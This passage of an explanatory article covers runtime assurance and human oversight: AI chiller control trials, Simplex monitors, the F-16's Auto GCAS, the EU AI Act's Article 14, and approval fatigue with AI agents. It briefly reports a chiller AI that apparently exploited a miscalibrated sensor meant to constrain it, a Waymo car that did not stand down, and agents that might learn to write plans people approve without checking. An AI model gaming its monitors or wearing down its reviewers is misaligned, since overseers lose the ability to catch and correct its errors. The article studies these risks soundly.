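2. It discards any action outside the fixed limits on settings. In one of the buildings, a chiller's target could be anywhere from 40°F to 52°F, so 45°F passes.
3. Ten neural networks each predict the highest supply temperature over the next 15 minutes. The program adds the standard deviation of their predictions to the average. If the average is 45.4°F and the standard deviation 0.3, the total is 45.7°F and the action passes. A rival action with an average of 45.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.6 fails at 46.2°F.
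4. The program ranks the remaining actions by predicted power use, with the same penalty for disagreement. An action at 400 kilowatts with a standard deviation of 10 beats one at 390 with a standard deviation of 30.
5. The local control system at the site checks the winning action against its own limits, then applies it.
6. Five minutes later, the program starts again with new readings.

Networks tend to disagree about situations that were rare in their training data, so the penalty steers the program away from actions that the data barely covers. But all ten networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. The local check instead protects against instructions that the cloud software got wrong or that changed in transit.

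Operators can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the ordinary rules it used before. In the two buildings, the system also switched back automatically if a reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no action passed all the checks. After someone switched the AI off by hand, it stayed off until a person switched it on again. MCAS, by contrast, could resume five seconds after a pilot's correction.

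### Trials in two commercial buildings

One trial took place at a plant that cooled part of a university campus, and the other at a plant that cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and left out the first two hours after each handover. This method gives better evidence than a comparison with an earlier period. The AI used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex. The ordinary rules had been tuned beforehand, so the savings might be larger in a typical building. The AI saved less when it was hot and demand was high, because the equipment was then running near capacity and the AI had few choices.

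The first models learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, and their predictions often didn't depend on the cooling settings at all, because the old rules had nearly always chosen the same ones. An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal this fault, since the predictions were good, but such a model is useless for choosing an action. It also disables the safety check in step 3, because if the predicted temperature doesn't depend on the action, either every action passes or none does.

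The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what engineers expected. Running two chillers instead of one at low load, for example, should use more energy, but early models showed no change. The team then gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from days when the AI was in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. The team accepted a larger average prediction error in some versions that did better on these tests.

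The operators' limits were hard to write down because a building manager can usually tell whether a given situation is acceptable but had never needed to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permissible action. The old rules also sometimes led to actions that the AI's limits prohibited, so the team relaxed those limits together with Trane, which supplied the building controls. Existing practice was a reasonable guide, but these conflicts show that a list of limits needs as much testing as the software that follows it.

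Learned control of this kind is still fairly rare. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a few other deployments, including cooling at sites of the telecom company TELUS and a 15,000-square-meter building in northern Europe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from commercial buildings as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's data centers as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, although the 2024 review does. The label matters little for safety, because the limits and the fallback work the same way however the software chose the action.

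### Taking over while there is still time

Engineers call this general pattern runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, does the job well, but nobody can prove it is always safe. A backup controller does less but is trusted to keep the system safe. A monitor compares the system's state with a boundary, and a switch passes control to the backup when the state is about to cross it.

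The monitor has to switch to the backup well before an accident. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state where nothing bad has happened yet, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the backup can still prevent an accident. The monitor must switch before the system leaves the safe set.

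A water tank shows how to find that point. The tank is 5 meters deep, with a floor area of 10 square meters. Up to 0.6 cubic meters of water flow in every minute, which raises the level by 6 centimeters. A learned program decides when to pump water out and likes to wait for cheap electricity. The backup simply starts the pump, which needs two minutes to get going and then removes 1 cubic meter a minute. The latest safe switching level is

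h = H − (q/A) × d = 5 − (0.6/10) × 2 = 4.88 meters

where H is the height of the tank, q the greatest inflow, A the floor area and d the pump's delay. At 4.95 meters the tank has not overflowed, but it will, because the water rises another 12 centimeters before the pump has any effect.

If the monitor checks the level once a minute, it also has to allow for the 6 centimeters the water could rise before the next check. It leaves the learned program in charge only if the present level plus 6 centimeters is 4.88 meters or less, so it starts the pump at any reading above 4.82 meters. A deadband, like the one for a chattering alarm, should then keep the pump running until the level falls to, say, 4.5 meters.

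This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned program works. The method's main attraction is that engineers can replace the program every week without proving again that the tank won't overflow. They still face the question Hobbs and colleagues call "who checks the checker?" and usually answer it by keeping the monitor, switch and backup simple enough to verify thoroughly.

However, the guarantee holds only if the numbers are right. If a storm brings in more than 1 cubic meter a minute, the pump can't keep up and no switching level is safe. If the gauge reads 10 centimeters low, the monitor won't act until the water is above 4.92 meters, and the tank will overflow. Engineers can allow for a known error by lowering the switching level by 10 centimeters, but every such margin limits how much money the learned program can save.

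In the building trials, the same problem arose with the chillers, which could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. The controller could safely switch one off only if the others could carry the load for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. An action could therefore pass every check and still leave the building short of cooling later. Luo and colleagues used fixed rules for this decision instead.

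### An F-16 that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic voice warned of the altitude, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

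Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex system in which the pilot is the primary controller. The backup is a single maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the maneuver began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. It starts the maneuver when the predicted path touches the buffer and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

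The designers measured the moment of activation by the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study of how late activation could be, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to settle on 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that should not bother an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was falling at an average of at least 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,350 feet.

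The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, and pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller buffers. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off.

More pilots would die if they switched the collision-avoidance system off than if it activated slightly late. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Suppose a more cautious version could prevent 99.5%, but pilots switched it off on one flight in 20 because it activated needlessly. It would then prevent only 94.5% of the crashes, assuming they were equally likely on every flight.

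The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, now credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The laboratory's count is 11 F-16s and 12 pilots, presumably because it is older. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s.

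Some of these pilots might have recovered without help, but not many, given how late the system acts. In two cases in 2020, it activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground while the pilots were unconscious. According to Popular Science, they regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. A count of saves shows that Auto GCAS is valuable but not how often it goes wrong, because the count leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

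### Who has the last word

Google stresses that its operators "are always in control". People should be able to override automation because they can know things that are missing from its model, such as that a low pass is deliberate. They are also the only protection left when the automation is wrong, as when the pilots of the 737 MAX needed a way to stop MCAS. Being able to turn Auto GCAS off also made test pilots trust it more, so this option may increase its use overall.

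But if a person had to approve every action, the student over Arizona would have died. The alternative to automatic recovery was shouting at the pilot, which the instructor did three times. Even a conscious pilot would struggle to approve a recovery in 1.5 seconds. Drivers in simulators and test cars needed almost twice that long, on average, to take back control from automation.

The late activation weakens the objection that Auto GCAS overrules the pilot. By the time it acts, nearly every pilot who knew about the ground would have pulled up, so the fact that this one hasn't is strong evidence that something is wrong. The system is also less of an exception to human control than it seems, because people make their decisions at other times:

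| | Cooling in the commercial buildings | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | People set the limits and switch the AI on | The pilot chooses the size of the buffers or turns the system off |
| At the moment of action | The software acts if the checks pass | The software acts without approval |
| During the action | People can switch the AI off | The pilot can interrupt the maneuver |
| Afterward | The ordinary rules run the plant | The pilot has control again as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground |

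Because pilots can interrupt the system, a disoriented pilot, like the one whose F-22 it saved over Alaska in June 2020, may feel that a correct recovery is going the wrong way and cancel it. But if pilots couldn't interrupt it, they could do nothing about a false fly-up into another aircraft, and more of them would probably turn the system off before takeoff. When there are only seconds to act, it seems right for the system to act without the pilot's approval and for the pilot to be able to cancel.

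Operators of a cooling plant usually have minutes to respond, so there is little reason to deny them the final decision. It is harder to keep their override effective after years of smooth operation, because leaving AI control helps only if the ordinary control rules still suit the plant. During the trials, those rules ran each building every other day, so any fault in them would soon have shown up. A plant that the AI runs all year should return to its ordinary rules occasionally to test them.

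### Dangers that nobody listed

A monitor checks only what its designers thought to include. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that Simplex-style systems for self-driving cars mostly check whether the next maneuver would cause a collision or leave the drivable area. They put less emphasis on whether a command keeps the car out of restricted areas or leaves it able to finish its trip. A car that turns into a closed but empty freeway lane, as Waymo's did, could pass every collision check.

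Adding checks helps, but they can conflict with one another, as the building managers' limits did. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that must avoid both the ground and a prohibited area. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the switch has to prioritize one, and avoiding the ground may take the aircraft into the prohibited area. A single monitor can look for a maneuver that avoids both, but it is more expensive and takes longer to develop.

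### When the monitor uses the faulty sensor

Both designs are most vulnerable when the monitor depends on the failed sensor. In one of the commercial buildings, a thermometer inside each chiller measured the temperature of the water leaving it, and another measured nearly the same water just downstream in the shared pipe. The chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher. The 45°F limit applied to the shared pipe's thermometer, so the AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F.

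Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it was if the shared thermometer was right. If the chiller's thermometer was right, the water really was at 47°F, and the AI had learned to exploit an error in the instrument meant to constrain it. The two readings alone don't show which thermometer was right, but a technician with a calibrated one could have found out in minutes. The automatic return to the ordinary rules wouldn't have helped, because the shared thermometer's reading never broke the limit.

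Auto GCAS shuts itself off when it detects bad data, because a computer with wrong data about which way is up could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But this means a pilot can lose the flight instruments and the automatic rescue at the same moment. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes such a case in South Korea on May 6, 2023.

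Eleven seconds after an F-16C took off from Osan Air Base into thick cloud, it partly lost electrical power, for reasons the investigators could not determine. The unit that combines GPS with inertial navigation stopped supplying valid data. Auto GCAS reported a failure and shut off. The loss also disabled a related function that lets a pilot manually start a recovery. The main horizon display was wrong, but it kept moving and showed no warning.

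About a minute later, it showed the nose jumping up 18 degrees in less than a second while the pilot was pushing the nose down. He saw the ground briefly through a gap in the clouds and used it to level the wings. Back in the cloud, the main display showed the nose high and the standby instrument showed it low. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) says the standby instrument was wrong too, but the investigators' finding on the cause mentions only a mismatch between the two. The pilot ejected safely 710 feet above the ground, less than three minutes after takeoff, and the $29 million jet was destroyed.

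The aircraft's computers had rejected the navigation data for use in automatic recovery, but the display kept showing it to the pilot as valid. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's autopilot used GPS positions despite their "invalid" mark. A warning on the aircraft's horizon display would have shown the pilot which instrument to distrust. He had trained for displays that freeze or go blank, but not for one that keeps working while showing wrong information.

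A warning would not have restored the automatic recovery, because the computer needs another source of the aircraft's attitude (its angle to the horizon) to perform it. Since the standby instrument disagreed with the main display, the computer would have needed a third source, with its own sensor and power supply, to identify the faulty one. In December 2023, another F-16C from the same wing crashed in bad weather after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Kunsan Air Base F-16C mishap*.

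The water tank needs only a cheap float switch at 4.8 meters, wired directly to the pump. The switch will start the pump in time even if the gauge has stuck at 4 meters and both the learned program and its monitor rely on that reading.

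## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to have human overseers who can watch them and step in. High-risk uses include critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. Article 14 lists what the overseers must be able to do, but it does not specify how an inspector would check whether the oversight works. Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

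### What the law requires

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company might be the provider and a hospital the deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

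- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar

Most of Article 14 describes a person on the loop, who doesn't have to approve each action. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera. Two competent people must separately verify each match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate checks make it harder for each person to rely on the other, as the people in Skitka's pairs may have done.

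The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

### When the duties apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the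 same two main dates as the amending law:

| Type of system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

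The exemption for existing systems covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. This could discourage improvements, because a provider that redesigns a confusing display might have to bring the entire system into compliance.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or machinery, which have their own safety laws. When regulators write detailed rules under those laws, they must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

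### How far the standards have progressed

A company can show that it complies by following a harmonized standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

The first such standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, lists it as applicable since October 14. But it covers quality management, or how a provider organizes and documents its work. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, connects it with Article 17 of the Act, not Article 14.

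The standard on human oversight was still a draft in August 2026, when DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment until October 7. The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists sections on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias. It also lists separate sections on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and one on what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The headings cover the right subjects but do not show how demanding the tests will be.

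The standards bodies can also skip the final vote on a draft if the national members respond favorably. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on the draft must then wait for the next version. This saves time, but if a commenter finds that a test is too easy, the first edition will still contain that test.

### What an inspector could measure

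An inspector can test a car's brakes without knowing who will drive it. Oversight depends on the people who do it, how tired they are and how many cases they handle. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with such requirements. Still, each one suggests something to measure:

| Requirement | Possible measurement |
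|---|---|
| Understand the system and notice anomalies | How many simulated faults overseers notice, including a frozen reading and a silent alarm system, and how quickly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | How often they accept wrong outputs mixed in with correct ones |
| Interpret the output | Whether they know what it implies, such as how many of 100 patients with an alert will have sepsis |
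| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Whether the override lasts, and whether it undoes what the system has already done |
| Stop the system safely | Whether it reaches a safe state under the worst conditions it is likely to meet, and whether the fallback works |
| Competence, training, authority and support | How many cases each person handles in an hour, and what happened to anyone who stopped the system |

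An inspector who checked only for a working stop control could miss serious faults. The 737 MAX would have passed such an inspection, although MCAS reactivated after pilots stopped it with the thumb switches, and the cutout switches did not undo the trim it had already applied.

Article 14's requirement that overseers can remain aware of automation bias is the one most likely to become a formality, because a provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual. Skitka's best-trained students could probably have passed a written test on automation bias, but they still followed many wrong instructions. An inspector therefore has to measure how overseers respond to wrong outputs.

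An inspector can measure how well an overseer catches serious errors by planting some. If the inspector wants evidence that the overseer catches more than 90% of them, 29 planted errors caught without a miss would be fairly good evidence, because someone who catches exactly 90% would do that only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The inspector should spread the errors over ordinary shifts, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

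### Handover, error detection and joint performance

How well human overseers must perform depends on the purpose of the oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, where the person must recognize a bad output and decide whether to override it. The third is for the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

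Handover is easiest when the system detects its own limits, but it may fail to do so. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, for example, did not request help. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection briefing, includes in its list of flawed assumptions the idea that automated systems will transfer control to people in atypical situations.

An overseer can be good at detecting errors and still make the results worse. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overturns. Oversight improves accuracy only if

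c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and people working alone are right in 85. An overseer corrects six of the AI's ten errors but wrongly overturns eight of its 90 correct outputs. Together they get 88 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. To do at least as well as the AI alone, the overseer could overturn at most 6.7% of its correct outputs. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time and the overseer still corrected 60% of its errors, the limit would be 0.6%.

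An inspector who counted only the errors that overseers caught would miss this. But accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If the six errors would have killed someone and the eight mistaken overrides only caused delays, the oversight is well worth having. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimize risks and doesn't require the human and the AI together to perform better than the AI alone.

### Oversight beyond the individual decision

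Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In real time, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. At the systemic level, a developer or clinical safety officer looks for drift across many patients and may have the model retrained. At the compliance level, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by requiring the hospital to have the model retrained.

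A template for documenting these human oversight arrangements was tested in four fields, including air traffic control. A controller can dismiss a false conflict alert in seconds, but engineers have to change the software to prevent more of them, and a regulator may have to insist on the change. In the hiring example, filling in the template showed that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

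The five abilities in Article 14 mostly concern real-time oversight, while the deployer's duty under Article 26 to monitor and suspend largely concerns oversight of the system as a whole. At Michigan, a nurse could ignore one sepsis alert, but pausing all of them took a committee. An inspector should therefore ask who has the authority to suspend a system, what evidence that person receives, and how long the last suspension took. Under a rule like Article 26, Waymo's refusal to stand down in Austin would at least have been a legal question.

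### The objection that oversight excuses bad tools

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm even when agencies follow them. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm, adding a reviewer does not make it safer. But the agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard, which makes it easier to adopt a tool it should have rejected. Gaube and colleagues cite Green in warning that oversight can create an illusion of control.

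The experiments support the first step of this argument. A hospital could have presented the Ohio State nursing students as the safeguard against wrong predictions, but those predictions made the students' judgment worse.

One reply to Green is that the Act does not rely on overseers alone. High-risk systems must also meet other requirements, such as those on accuracy, and Article 14 is meant in particular for the risks that remain after those requirements are applied. A hospital therefore can't lawfully use a reviewer to make up for a system that fails them. This reply holds only if the authorities enforce those requirements as seriously as they check for a named overseer.

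Green proposes institutional review. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a say in the decision. Testing the intended overseers before deployment would supply much of that evidence. If they can't catch enough planted errors under a normal workload, the agency can change the display, hire more people, narrow the tool's use or reject it. Such testing seems to be the best answer to Green's criticism, because the agency could use the tool only if its overseers had shown they could correct it. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test, though a strong standard could.

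### Who gets the blame

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish described how an operator with little real control can become a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A law that requires companies to name an overseer could make this easier, since they would know in advance whom to blame.

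Uber's test car in Tempe shows how a company can make a human operator the last protection. Other people's decisions about staffing, braking and alerts put the driver in that position. She was also at fault for choosing to watch a show, but that does not reduce Uber's fault.

The Act places the duties on the provider and deployer rather than on the overseer. Because it requires that overseers have authority and support, an inspector has grounds to ask whether the person had enough time, information and power to act. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias between the provider and deployer. If an overseer accepts a wrong output, the provider can still blame the deployer's training, and the deployer can blame the provider's display. Results from testing those staff on that display would make it harder for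 either to do so.

### Approval fatigue with AI agents

AI agents often ask users for permission as they carry out the steps of a task, such as editing files, running programs or making payments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the number of requests wears users down until they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. If an agent asks 100 times a day and each proper review takes 30 seconds, the reviews take 50 minutes a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see one about every ten working days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

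The second part of the argument is that people who leave the work to an agent get less practice and become less able to recognize its mistakes. They may also become worse at taking over, which is when they need the skill most. Developers may then treat the hasty approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. The agent could learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without much thought.

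The paper reviews other people's research and does not test the whole chain. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervised it. The evidence on approval fatigue is partly self-reported. But the mechanism is plausible, since in laboratory studies people also checked reliable automation less when they had other work to do.

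Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will handle agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts. People could also adapt by approving everything, which is easy. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but they do not expect better explanations to solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no display can make up for an exhausting shift. They add that expecting better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

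Their proposed remedies are more specific than Article 14. Developers can let agents take low-risk actions freely, check routine properties automatically and group related actions into one review. For important decisions, users can record their own view before seeing the agent's, which would also have kept the nursing students' first judgment independent. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly work unaided. They can also plant errors and give anyone who misses them a rest or more training.

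An inspector could look for approval fatigue in a deployer's logs. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer for complicated actions than for simple ones, people may have stopped checking. Reviewers also get faster with experience, so the inspector would need planted errors to tell skill from inattention. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that short reviews look bad can leave the window open longer.

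Many coding and office agents will fall outside Article 14 because their uses are not high-risk. Among those it covers, the hardest case is an agent, or a group of agents, that acts too quickly for anyone to follow. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems of interacting agents, which may need limits that developers build in before deployment. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under a strict reading, an agent nobody can follow would be kept off the market, however accurate it is. Under a looser reading, built-in limits and later review would be enough. The draft standard's section on infeasible intervention may determine which reading companies follow.
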